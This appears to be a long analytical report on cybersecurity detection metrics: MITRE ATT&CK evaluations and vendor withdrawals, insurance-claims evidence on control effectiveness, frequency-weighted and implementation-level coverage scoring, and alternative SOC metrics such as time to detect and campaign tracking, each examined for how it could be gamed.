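TechSpective (2025) reports that CrowdStrike announced 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. Its president, Michael Sentonas, criticized vendors who raise huge numbers of alerts to "game the test", and said customers could never use such a product. CrowdStrike benefits from this argument, but Forrester's counts support it. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of detections per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. Forrester attributes the small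 numbers mainly to products grouping related alerts into one case, not to their detecting less.

MITRE dropped another protection test, in which an attacker changed which outside login services a company trusts. MITRE found this change too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. Dropping the test was fair to the vendors, but defenders face the same problem with real intruders, and the published results do not reflect it.

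Vendors have become a little more careful in their advertising. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reported that they avoided declaring outright victory, although several still highlighted 100% rates in particular categories.

### How the average rose as vendors left

Participation grew for several years and then collapsed. The figures up to 2022 come from Shen and colleagues, and the later figures and all the averages from Techzine:

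| Round | Attackers emulated | Vendors | Reported detection scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 | – |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 | – |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | – |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | Average 75% |
| 2023 | Turla | 29 | Average 73% |
| 2024 | Cl0p, LockBit and North Korean groups | 19 | Two-thirds of vendors below 50% |
| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 | Average almost 100% |

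Some accounts give 30 vendors for 2023, apparently because they include one that withdrew during the test.

An average can rise because weak performers leave. If 13 of 19 vendors score 40% and the other six score 98%, the average is 58%. If 11 of the low scorers then drop out, the average of the remaining eight is about 84%, though no product has improved. Techzine gives the departure of weaker participants as part of its explanation for the 2025 results.

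The lists of participants suggest that some returning vendors also improved. Eleven of the 19 vendors from 2024 did not return in 2025, and CrowdStrike, Acronis and Cyberani joined the eight that did. If two-thirds of the 2024 vendors scored below 50%, that group had 12 or 13 members. At most ten of them can have left, because the eleven departures included Palo Alto Networks, which says it achieved 100% in 2024. At least two of the returning vendors must therefore have scored below 50% in 2024, and they must have done far better in 2025 for the average to be close to 100%.

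The vendors may have improved their products or prepared more carefully. The 2024 scores may also have been unusually low. According to Techzine, some of them depended on success at an earlier stage, so one missed alert could count as two failures. MITRE emulates different attackers and changes its method each year, so the averages can't show which explanation is right. For the same reason, Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, warns against using the tests to track products over time.

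An average detection score of nearly 100% does little to help buyers tell products apart, even if every vendor earned its score honestly. Techzine compares the evaluation to an exam, which should produce a range of marks. If nearly every vendor gets full marks for detection, buyers have to compare false positives and alert counts instead.

### Why Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew

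The three best-known vendors to leave in 2025 were not obviously weak performers. Microsoft had advertised its results as recently as December 2024.

All three gave much the same reason for withdrawing. In June, Selvaraj (2025) wrote in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that withdrawing would let Microsoft concentrate on its internal security program and new products. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on "customer-focused initiatives". Palo Alto Networks also cited its engineering and testing resources, but emphasized that it would keep taking part in other independent tests. In the same statement, it mentioned its 100% detection results in the previous two rounds.

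The staff time required is a believable explanation for the companies' withdrawal. Chelmo describes teams spending months preparing a product and working through the results with MITRE. Clancy, who was in close contact with the three companies, agreed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that taking part required a lot of staff time. But the companies had committed that time for years, so it doesn't fully explain their withdrawal unless the work had increased or the benefit had fallen.

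There are signs that the evaluations had become more work for vendors and that their benefit was doubtful. Clancy conceded that MITRE tries to make each test harder than the last and may have gone too far in 2025. A product manager at ManageEngine, another security vendor, said the new alert counts and cloud tests added work. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thought they had become a distraction from building better products.

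Neither Gofman nor Garrity was speaking for a company that withdrew, and Gofman's employer took part that year and advertised a perfect result. Still, their explanation fits the incentives. A vendor that has already advertised 100% twice gains little from a third perfect result, while a lower one gives its competitors something to advertise. Chelmo says a poor result means months of damage control. The test's growing difficulty would increase that risk, and the companies would have had little reason to mention it publicly.

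If this is right, adding measures that are harder to game can drive away the vendors that buyers most want to compare. MITRE can't prevent that while participation is voluntary. The evidence is only circumstantial, though, and the reasons the companies gave may be the main ones.

### MITRE's response and the 2026 round

In MITRE's public explanation for the decline, Trifiletti attributes changes in participation to the "natural tempo" of the program and to vendors balancing their products against the market. Clancy was more specific, admitting that MITRE's annual forum where vendors helped set the objectives of the next test had lapsed. He promised to bring it back for 2026. MITRE also set up an advisory council in February 2026 for the whole ATT&CK program, including the evaluations.

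A forum could help MITRE avoid mistakes like the double failures of 2024, but it also gives the companies being tested some influence over the test. MITRE seems to have been aware of this. In *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), a schedule of events for a security conference in March, the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense promised that Enterprise 2026 would have "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". The scoring framework is a notable change for a program that had always refused to give scores. A shared counting rule would make it harder for five vendors to come first, but a single official score would also give vendors one number to aim for.

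As of early December, MITRE does not appear to have published scoring details, a participant list or any results for the 2026 enterprise round. It released the results of the previous two rounds in December. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations without making adjustments for the scenario. The company did not specify the enterprise round, and it was not on the 2024 enterprise list, although it says it took part in an evaluation that year.

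Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have joined another testing program, PIVOT, which the British company SE Labs is running over six months. Its testers imitate known attacker groups and follow each attack to the end, recording whether a product only detected the attack or stopped it before it did serious harm. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results, expected in January 2027. Palo Alto Networks' return to a demanding test suggests that it objected to MITRE's program, or to that program's cost, more than to outside testing in general.

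## Do organizations with higher coverage suffer fewer successful attacks?

No published study appears to compare organizations' ATT&CK coverage scores with the attacks they later suffered. The nearest evidence comes from insurers and brokers, who know which of their clients made a claim. They have asked many clients about their defenses, but not about how many techniques their rules cover.

### What insurance claims show

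For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, analysts at the insurance broker compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each yes-or-no question they calculated a "signal strength":

$$\text{signal strength} = \frac{P(\text{incident} \mid \text{control absent})}{P(\text{incident} \mid \text{control present})}$$

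An incident here is a claim or a notice that a claim might follow. A value of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to report an incident as firms with it.

| Control | Firms that have it | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings (hardening) | 96% | 5.58 |
| Management of local administrator privileges | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced endpoint security | 82% | 2.23 |
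| SOC with alert thresholds and SIEM monitoring | 88% | 2.19 |
| SOC with extra capabilities, such as 24-hour operation | 85% | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication for all administrator access | – | 0.85 |

The question about SIEM monitoring comes closest to a coverage score. Firms that answered yes were less than half as likely to report an incident. But a SOC would have answered yes whether it had twenty rules or two thousand, so the result can't show whether the extra rules helped.

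These ratios also can't be read as the effects of the controls. Taken literally, the last row means that protecting administrator accounts made firms more likely to suffer an incident. Marsh McLennan treats that value as no discernible effect, and a likely explanation is that the firms differed in other ways. The analysts considered each control in isolation, so a firm that does everything well improves the result for every control it has. The figure for hardening depends on the 4% of firms that lacked it, and they probably neglected other things too.

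Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) summarizes a later round of the research, in which logging and monitoring ranked third, behind hardening and EDR. Each 25% increase in EDR deployment across laptops and workstations was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. This is evidence for covering more machines, but a heatmap of techniques doesn't measure how many machines are covered. By then 91% of firms had EDR, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), so simply having it no longer distinguished one firm from another.

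Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that, in the same research, organizations that actively tune their SIEM rules gain more value than those that don't. This is the best available hint about rule quality, and it fits the view that maintaining rules matters more than counting them. However, tuning can mean widening a rule or adding exclusions to it, and the finding doesn't separate the two.

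Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies (11 from industry and seven from academia) that link security controls to real incidents or losses. The strongest predictors were how much of a firm's network attackers could reach and how quickly the firm installed security patches. Monitoring also seemed to help, but the evidence came only from questionnaires, because researchers can't see a firm's monitoring by scanning its network from outside. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. If that holds for detection rules, the coverage score leaves out the more important factor, because it only counts whether a rule exists for each technique.

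In the insurer At-Bay's more recent *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), 60% of the victims of Akira, the most active ransomware group among its 2025 claims, had a leading EDR product. Whether those products helped depends on how many of all At-Bay customers had one. If 60% did, they were as likely to become victims as customers without one. If 90% did, they were only one-sixth as likely.

At-Bay also reports that the only Akira victims to avoid full encryption had a leading EDR product with people monitoring it around the clock. The comparison includes only victims, and the firms that avoided full encryption may have been better prepared in other ways. Still, an alert at 3 a.m. is probably of little use if nobody reads it until morning, and a firm's coverage score would be the same with or without overnight monitoring.

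### Why a direct test would be hard

Suppose a researcher wanted to compare firms with high and low coverage scores over one year. Serious incidents are rare. The cyber insurer Coalition had a claims rate of 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of firms needed in each group is roughly

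$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the claim rates in the two groups. If high coverage halved the rate from 1.54% to 0.77%, the study would need about 3,000 firms in each group.

It is too optimistic to assume that better coverage would halve all claims, because many have little to do with detection rules. At-Bay found that 52% of its claims began with email, often as fraud, and another 14% began through a vendor or customer. Only 24% began with an attacker using remote access, such as a VPN (software employees use to connect to a company network from outside). If better coverage halved only the remote-access claims, and the researcher counted only those, each group would need about 12,700 firms. An insurer the size of Coalition, which has over 100,000 policyholders, could find enough firms, but most small businesses probably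 don't keep a coverage map.

Firm size can also make coverage look harmful even when it reduces risk. At-Bay's customers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million filed claims nearly seven times as often as those below $25 million, and large firms are also more likely to have a SOC that writes rules. For example, small firms might have a 1% risk of an incident and large firms a 6.7% risk, with high coverage reducing both by a fifth. If 80% of high-coverage firms were large and 80% of low-coverage firms were small, 4.4% of the high-coverage group would suffer an incident, compared with 2.1% of the low-coverage group.

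Researchers can correct for an organization's size, but size can have a much larger effect than security. Woods and Seymour cite a study of shared web hosts in which the number of addresses and domains a host managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Other differences are harder to correct for. For example, financial firms invest heavily in security but still suffer many incidents because attackers target them more.

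Firms can also report only the intrusions they detect, so a firm with better detection can look less secure. Ransomware is a better outcome to study in this respect because attackers tell their victims about the attack.

Time to detection is also hard to study from public records. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) calculated an average duration of 517 days from five documented hacking campaigns, leaving out two that each lasted a single day. More importantly, a campaign's length doesn't measure how long any one victim took to notice it, and campaigns enter ATT&CK only after somebody has reported them.

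### A few techniques account for most sightings

The argument for coverage rests only partly on claims data. If attackers keep using the same few techniques, a team that can detect them ought to catch more intruders. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up the Sightings Ecosystem to find out how much attackers rely on a few techniques. Organizations including Fortinet, Verizon Business and JP Morgan Chase contribute anonymous records of techniques they have detected in real networks.

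The first edition had about 1.1 million sightings from April 2019 to July 2021, and the 15 most common techniques made up 90% of them. The second, described in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results*, had more than 1.6 million from August 2021 to September 2023. Its sightings covered 173 of the 201 techniques then in the Enterprise catalog, and the top 15 made up 82% of them. Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) was the most common, followed by Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027), in which attackers disguise their code.

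This supports the case for setting priorities, but the 82% is a share of sightings, not of attacks. One intrusion can produce a thousand records of suspicious commands and a single record of a stolen password. The example of ten rules and ten techniques depended on the share of intrusions that involve the chosen techniques, which can't be determined from counts of events. That share could be higher than 82%, since an intruder usually uses several techniques, or lower if a few incidents produced most of the records.

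The sightings also include only what contributors' tools detected. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introduction* warns that changes over time may reflect the community's ability to detect techniques more than attackers' use of them. If no contributor has a rule for a technique, it will look unused. A team that sets its priorities from these counts may therefore write more rules for techniques the industry already detects well.

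According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Additional Analysis*, nearly 80% of the records had not been checked by a person, and about 90% came from Windows. Sightings of some techniques rose abruptly, and the staff couldn't tell whether attackers' behavior or contributors' settings had changed. Seven techniques fell out of the top 15, including Scheduled Task/Job, which had ranked first in the earlier edition. A team that had planned its work from the earlier list would have found nearly half of those techniques missing from the later one.

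Other sources produce different lists. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023) combines 22 public sources of technique statistics, and each type of source had a different top ten. More of the sources reported Valid Accounts than any other technique, yet it isn't among the top 15 in the second Sightings edition. This is probably because a login with a stolen password looks normal to automatic tools, while incident investigators can work out how the intruder got in. More than a third of techniques did not appear in any of the 22 sources.

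### Weighting the score by frequency

A team could use such data to give common techniques more weight:

$$\text{weighted score} = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a technique's share of observed use, and $c_i$ is 1 if the team has a rule for the technique and 0 if it doesn't. A team with rules for only the 15 most common techniques in the second Sightings edition would have scored 7% on ordinary coverage but 82% on weighted coverage.

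The result depends heavily on where the weights come from. In this invented example, two teams divide a catalog of five techniques between them:

| Technique | Weight from automatic alerts | Weight from investigations | Team with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | 50% | 25% | A |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | 30% | 15% | A |
| Account Discovery | 10% | 15% | B |
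| Valid Accounts | 5% | 40% | B |
| Clipboard Data | 5% | 5% | B |

Team B has the higher ordinary score, 60% to 40%. With weights from automatic alerts, Team A leads 80% to 20%. With weights from investigations, Team B leads again, 60% to 40%. Weighting stops a rule for clipboard theft from counting as much as one for malicious commands. But it doesn't improve the rules, and one narrow rule for a very broad technique can now account for half the available points.

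The Center worked with Microsoft and other companies to develop a method that ranks techniques by prevalence, choke points and actionability. Prevalence is how often attackers use a technique, which the developers took from the first Sightings edition. A choke point is a technique where many attack paths meet or branch out, such as Process Injection. Actionability is the opportunity to detect or block a technique, judged from published security controls and public rules such as Sigma's. The developers studied 22 ransomware attacks to produce a list of ten techniques, and they built a calculator that adjusts the ranking to a team's operating systems, existing controls and monitoring.

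The choke-point criterion addresses a weakness of frequency counts, because many attacks can depend on a step that is rarely recorded. Actionability is a sensible criterion for short-term planning, since there is no point in starting with a technique that can't be detected. But it favors techniques that already have public detection rules, so a low rank may mean only that defenders haven't found a good way to detect the technique.

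Rahi and colleagues count attackers instead of events. They examined 44 attacker groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted healthcare. A technique went into their top tier if at least ten of the 44 had used it. Six were enough if ATT&CK listed no more than two data sources for detecting the technique, because the researchers treat limited detection guidance as a reason for more urgency. They also included techniques linked to software flaws that ransomware groups had exploited. None of the resulting 42 priorities came from Reconnaissance. The researchers attribute this to how little evidence reconnaissance leaves behind and warn that it is not a reason to ignore it.

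### One alert for every seven simulated attacks

Simulations can show how often attacker behavior leads to an alert. Picus Security sells software that runs simulated attacks against customers' defenses, so it has a commercial interest in finding failures. It publishes the combined results in its annual Blue Report. The 2025 edition covered more than 160 million simulations between January and June 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*. Customers' systems logged 54% of the simulated attacks but raised alerts for only 14%.

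ThreatCluster's *Picus Research Reveals Gaps in Post-Compromise Cyber Defense Effectiveness* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition covered more than 338 million simulations. Logging had improved to 58%, but the additional telemetry evidently hadn't led to more alerts, which were still at 14%.

Picus also examined why rules failed. In 2025, half of the failures involved log collection and 24% involved performance, such as rules too slow or demanding for the SIEM, according to The Hacker News. By 2026, performance problems had risen to 49%, SecurityBrief US reports.

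One alert in seven is less alarming than it sounds if each simulation represents a single action. Suppose an intruder takes ten actions, and each has an independent 14% chance of raising an alert. The chance of at least one alert is then

$$1 - 0.86^{10} \approx 0.78$$

In practice the chances aren't independent, because a broken log feed can hide several actions at once. Some actions shouldn't raise alerts, and others may not need to because another defense has blocked them. Picus's customers are not a random sample of organizations, and a customer that runs more simulations presumably counts for more in the total.

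For these reasons, 14% is a poor estimate of how many real intrusions companies notice. It is better evidence that collecting records and having rules don't reliably produce alerts. The simulations stop at the alert, so they can't measure how many losses a better result would have prevented.

### The case for keeping the map

The best argument for the heatmap is that it provides a shared vocabulary, a way to see gaps and a place to start, none of which requires a coverage percentage.

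Common technique names are valuable because they let strangers combine what they know. Without them, Cyentia could hardly have compared 22 sources, and a team couldn't overlay its own rules on the techniques that other companies report. The names needn't be perfect for this. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says that one analyst may label an event as PowerShell and another as Valid Accounts, and it recommends recording both. That is good advice for describing an attack, but if a manager rewards green cells, it also gives people an excuse to add tags, which makes the vocabulary less useful to everyone.

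A map of gaps also works best when nobody has a reason to hide them. Frequency data can help a team decide which red cells deserve attention, but each weak rule written to earn a bonus hides a gap the team might have needed to see. The map stays useful for planning only if managers accept that some cells will remain red.

As a starting point, the map helps most when a team has monitoring in place but no plan for its detection rules. Microsoft presents the shorter list of techniques as a way for new defenders to focus, and ten techniques are much easier to work through than 227. The map can still serve this purpose under some pressure to raise the score, because a first rule for a common technique is often both useful and easy to write. The pressure does more harm later, when the team has finished the useful rules and the score is still below target.

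A small company with no security staff probably shouldn't start with a coverage heatmap, even a good one. The evidence for hardening and prompt patching is stronger than the evidence for adding detection rules. At-Bay traced 73% of its 2025 ransomware claims to VPNs, so a company that uses a VPN would do better to secure it and arrange for someone to answer alerts at night before mapping its coverage.

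## What do practitioners propose instead, and can it be gamed too?

A security team that stops reporting a coverage percentage still needs a way to tell whether its defenses are improving. Practitioners have proposed scoring coverage more finely, running regular simulated attacks, measuring how long it takes to notice an intruder, tracking whole attack campaigns, and using pairs of measures to check each other. Any of these could become a target too, so the team needs to ask how someone could improve each result without improving the defenses.

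### Counting the ways to schedule a task

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published the most detailed alternative to the heatmap in September 2026, as part of the Summiting the Pyramid project. Feffer explains that the alternative divides each technique into implementations, which are behaviorally distinct ways of carrying it out. Two attackers who run the same command with different file names are using the same implementation. An attacker who gets the same result through a different part of the system is using a different implementation.

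Feffer's example is Scheduled Task (T1053.005). Windows can run a program automatically at a set time, and intruders use this to rerun their own programs later. They can create the task with the utility `schtasks.exe`, with PowerShell, or by writing directly to the Registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two of them, the team reports its implementation coverage as 2/8. Another team might detect all eight, but a heatmap would show the same green cell for both.

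The Center's older documentation compares several possible rules for scheduled tasks, and three of them show how this happens:

| How the intruder creates the task | Sigma rule for `schtasks.exe` | Rule for Windows event 4698 | Rule for the task Registry keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| `schtasks.exe` | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| PowerShell | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Task Scheduler's graphical interface | Missed | Detected | Detected |
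| Writing directly to the Registry | Missed | Missed | Detected |

Any one of these rules would turn the T1053.005 cell green, although the first detects one of the four methods and the last detects all four.

### How the calculator works

The Center's Detection Coverage Calculator automates this comparison, starting from a catalog of implementations. The Center built the catalog by combining ATT&CK's descriptions and procedure examples with tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small scripts that each carry out a technique. It then used a language model to break this material down into each implementation's steps and required system interactions, such as creating a Registry key.

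A second component links those interactions to individual fields in Windows Security events and Sysmon records. For example, an intruder who writes a task directly to the Registry has to create a key in a particular place. Sysmon records this as event 12 and puts the key's location in the `TargetObject` field. A rule that searches that field for the right location can detect this implementation, which a rule that searches for `schtasks.exe` would miss.

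The calculator reads a team's rules in Sigma format, identifies which fields they search, and reports which implementations they can observe. It also looks up robustness and precision scores for those fields in a "scoring dictionary". Robustness measures how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid, and precision measures how well it separates attacks from normal activity.

The older documentation shows how analysts scored robustness by hand. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense uses five levels. Level 1 is for values that an attacker can change with almost no effort, such as a file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if a single byte of the file changes. Level 5 is for signals that any use of the technique produces. A letter shows whether the record comes from an application (A), the part of Windows where ordinary programs run (U), or the kernel (K), which is the core of the operating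 system. Records from deeper in the system are harder to tamper with.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scheduled Task/Job* scores the Sigma rule for `schtasks.exe` at 1K, the lowest level, and the Registry rule at 5K. The `schtasks.exe` rule has two main conditions: the command line must contain `/create`, and the program's name must end in `schtasks.exe`. The first is fairly hard to avoid because the utility is part of Windows and the attacker doesn't have its source code, but an attacker can avoid the second by copying the utility and renaming it. Both conditions must be true for an alert, so the weaker one determines the score.

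### When the most robust rule is the noisiest

Legitimate software can't avoid producing the robust signals either. Suppose a company's machines create 2,000 harmless tasks a day and an intruder creates one. The Registry rule would detect the intruder's task, but only one of its 2,001 alerts would be real. In practice the proportion would be even lower, because the rule also matches other changes under the same keys.

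The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection* therefore prefers event 4698, which scores 4A. Windows records this event when someone creates a task by any of the first three methods in the table. A team then excludes tasks it knows to be harmless.

Excluding tasks by the program they run is safer than excluding them by name. Windows ignores a task's name when it runs the task, so an intruder can give a malicious task an approved name, but an intruder who enters an approved program can run only that program. The Center's example is an Adobe task whose program is in a folder that intruders can't modify without elevated permissions. The maintainers of Sigma's shadow-copy rule made a much broader exclusion, covering the whole Program Files folder. The Center also advises teams to keep their exclusions secret and review them regularly, for example every six months.

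A standard dictionary gives a signal the same precision score everywhere, but how noisy the signal is depends on the organization. Scheduling a task with PowerShell may be routine at a company whose administrators automate heavily and very suspicious at a small law firm. The robustness scores mostly avoid this problem.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also tried the approach on real rules. *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs and concluded that their ATT&CK tags alone did not reveal the depth or quality of coverage. In the second part, on the hacking group Volt Typhoon, high technique coverage masked gaps in implementation coverage, robustness and precision. These case studies support the criticism of heatmaps. They are weaker evidence for the replacement, because a new score can differ from the old one without predicting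 which intruders a team will notice.

### Raising the calculator's scores

The simplest way to cheat would be to give the calculator rules that nobody uses. It reads rules from a folder or from GitHub, so a team could download a public collection and score it without ever turning the rules on. The score also wouldn't show whether the team lacked the telemetry the rules need.

A team could also switch on the Registry rule and tell analysts to ignore its alerts. It would then have complete implementation coverage of scheduled tasks and excellent robustness. Managers should be able to see the problem in the precision score, but only if they look at all three scores. If they combine the scores into one number, or ask only for implementation coverage, switching on the noisy rule becomes the easiest way to raise the number.

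If the new calculator ignores exclusions, as the older method does, a maintainer could also keep adding them without lowering a rule's robustness score. The Center left the question of how exclusions affect robustness for future research. The Sigma rule for `schtasks.exe`, for example, ignores accounts with "AUTHORI" in their names, which include SYSTEM, the powerful built-in account that Windows itself uses. An intruder who has taken over SYSTEM can run the utility under its real name without raising an alert.

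The total number of implementations is also partly a matter of judgment. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job*, attackers can hide a task from Windows' own tools by deleting one of its Registry values. A score of 2/8 becomes 2/9 if the catalog lists this as a separate implementation, but doesn't change if the catalog lists it as an extra step in an existing one. A shared catalog at least prevents each team from choosing whichever total gives it a better score.

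A more basic limitation is that the catalog includes only implementations that people have documented or written tests for, so a team can score 8/8 without covering every possible one. Suppose two teams both have 8/8, one with eight narrow rules and the other with the Registry rule. If an attacker finds a ninth way to create a task, the narrow rules will probably miss it. The Registry rule will probably detect it, as long as Windows still has to store the task under the same keys. A rule's robustness therefore gives some indication of whether it will detect unlisted methods, which implementation coverage can't give.

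### Running the attacks

Adversary emulation avoids some of these problems because it checks what happens when somebody carries out an attack. Software can repeat the attacks every day, and the team can report what share of them raised an alert. A rule that was written but never deployed would fail this test, as would one that receives no telemetry.

Such tests could find many problems. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on research into 14,652 detections, which found that 47% needed fixing and that one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques had coverage gaps.

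But teams can tune their rules to known tests. frack113's *Welcome to my sigma redcannary cover project* lists Atomic Red Team tests and shows which ones have a Sigma rule that should match. Tests that compress files with WinZip or RAR on Windows have a check mark, while one that uses `gzip` on Linux and Mac has a cross. The list is useful for finding out whether a rule works, but a team with a bonus for passing tests could also use it to write rules that match the scripts instead of the behavior. For instance, if a test always creates a task with the same name, a rule that looks for that name will pass every time but miss almost every real intruder.

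Good results from both emulation and the Center's calculator may also be less reassuring than they seem, because Atomic Red Team helped supply the catalog of implementations. A team that tests itself with the same library is partly repeating the same check.

The percentage can rise even if nobody changes a rule. Suppose a team passes 30 of 100 tests. If it runs the 30 successful tests ten times each and the 70 failed tests once each, it can report that 300 of 370 simulated attacks, or 81%, raised an alert. Counting each test once prevents this. Changing file names, tools and the order of steps between runs makes it harder to tune rules to the scripts, though someone then has to write the variations and check that they still work.

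### Time to detect and respond

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would rather SOCs didn't report numbers about rules at all. In advice from April 2026, Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that a SOC should be judged by whether it detects attacks and responds to them in time. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports that he calls time to detect and time to respond the only reportable metrics that show a SOC is working.

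Chismon's objections to other metrics closely follow Goodhart's law. Analysts who have to close tickets quickly will dismiss alerts as false positives, and those judged by how many rules they write will write ineffective ones. Measuring log volume encourages a SOC to collect data that doesn't help it detect anything. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* adds that the extra data may leave less room to store useful records for long periods.

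Time to detect can mislead as well, because it leaves out attacks that were never detected. Suppose ten intruders enter each of two companies. The first company finds the five easy ones after one hour and the other five after 100 hours, for an average of 50.5 hours. The second also finds the five easy ones after one hour but never finds the rest, so its average is one hour, and it appears to be about 50 times faster even though it caught half as many intruders.

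A SOC could also improve its average by measuring from the first alert instead of from the intruder's first action. Or it could shorten its time to respond by declaring an attack over too early.

Chismon recommends red and purple teams partly because real attacks on a well-defended organization should be rare. A red team attacks secretly, as an intruder would. In a purple team, testers and defenders work together openly. In either case, the testers know how many attacks they made and when each began, so a missed attack can count against the SOC. The two companies could then report the share of attacks they found within a week, which would be 100% for the first and 50% for the second.

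Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* recommends measuring how long defenders take to detect, contain and evict the red team. Eviction is a useful addition because the testers know whether they have really lost access. The article rejects counting the vulnerabilities a red team finds, since that doesn't show whether the company is getting better at stopping attackers.

SOC managers still need other numbers to run the service from week to week. Chismon accepts this but advises against reporting them to outsiders, and arguably even to the analysts. This is nearly the opposite of what WWT's *When a Metric Becomes the Mission* calls Pearson's Law, the management principle that performance improves much more when people report what they measure. Both could be right. Reporting a number probably does make it improve, which is a good reason not to report numbers that people can improve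 in harmful ways.

Some of the internal measures that Chismon suggests would be easy to game if they became targets. Analysts could mark threat reports as read after skimming them, or collect certificates for tools they never use. Chismon also suggests tracking the percentage of relevant machines that send the right logs. This percentage is more closely tied to whether the rules can work, but a manager could raise it by leaving neglected machines off the inventory.

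### Tracking whole campaigns

Rick Howard, who writes about cybersecurity strategy, would organize the dashboard around attackers' campaigns instead of techniques. In *Stop Measuring ATT&CK Coverage. Start Tracking Adversary Campaigns*, Howard (2026) estimates that between 1,000 and 1,500 campaigns are active on any given day. The proposed dashboard has a row for each campaign, showing how many of the organization's security controls (detection rules and other defenses) correspond to its procedures and how many of those controls have fired in the past 30 days. Further columns break both counts down by 16 stages of an attack.

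Suppose the group Wicked Spider uses 100 procedures in a campaign. Howard thinks the group is unlikely to be in the network if controls fire for only one of them, but probably is if they fire for 80. A heatmap can't support this kind of reasoning because it doesn't show whether 23 warnings about stolen credentials belong to one campaign or to 23 separate ones.

But different campaigns share many procedures, and some controls often fire when there is no intruder. In Howard's illustration, 20 of the 95 controls associated with the group DarkSide have fired, which Howard treats as a strong sign that DarkSide is in the network. If each control has a one-in-five chance of a false alarm in any month, about 19 will fire in a month when nobody has broken in. With 1,500 rows, some campaigns would look alarming every month by chance. Howard says dashboards should show how unique the signals are, and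 this seems essential.

A team could easily inflate the number of controls it has deployed. One broad PowerShell rule might correspond to hundreds of campaigns, so adding it would improve hundreds of rows. Teams have less reason to manipulate the number of controls that have fired, since a high number suggests an intrusion and a low one could mean that the controls are broken. That number is more useful for prompting an investigation than for grading a team.

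Howard's plan also depends on known campaigns. A new group would have no row, though it might reuse enough familiar procedures to make another row look suspicious.

### Pairing one measure with another

Practitioners commonly propose pairing each metric with a counter-metric that should get worse if people game the first. Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* calls a single metric useless on its own. It suggests comparing detection accuracy with average time to detect. If accuracy is low but detection is fast, there may be room to improve accuracy without slowing detection much.

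CyberCX, a security company, warns that a team judged only on the accuracy of its investigations could spend too long reconciling all the data. It says that measuring average times to detect and respond can also encourage behavior that works against the purpose of those measures.

Pairing metrics works only if one measures what the other leaves out. For example, a SOC can improve both its accuracy (the share of alerts that turn out to be real) and its time to detect by raising alerts only for the most obvious attacks, because neither metric includes missed attacks. Adding a third metric, the share of test attacks that the SOC found, would reveal the problem.

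Implementation coverage and waiting time make a better pair. A practitioner writing for the Cloud Security Alliance uses Kingman's equation, a formula from the study of queues, to monitor how busy a SOC is. For a single analyst, the average time that an alert waits is roughly

$$W \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2} \cdot \tau$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the analyst's capacity in use, $c_a$ and $c_s$ measure how irregular the arrival of alerts and the time needed to handle them are, and $\tau$ is the average handling time. If noisy new rules raise $\rho$ from 70% to 90% and nothing else changes, the first fraction rises from 2.3 to 9, so alerts wait almost four times as long. The practitioner warns that the quality of decisions also falls steeply above about 70%. A team that added the noisy Registry rule to get a perfect coverage score would therefore pay for it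 in waiting time, unless its analysts closed the alerts without reading them.

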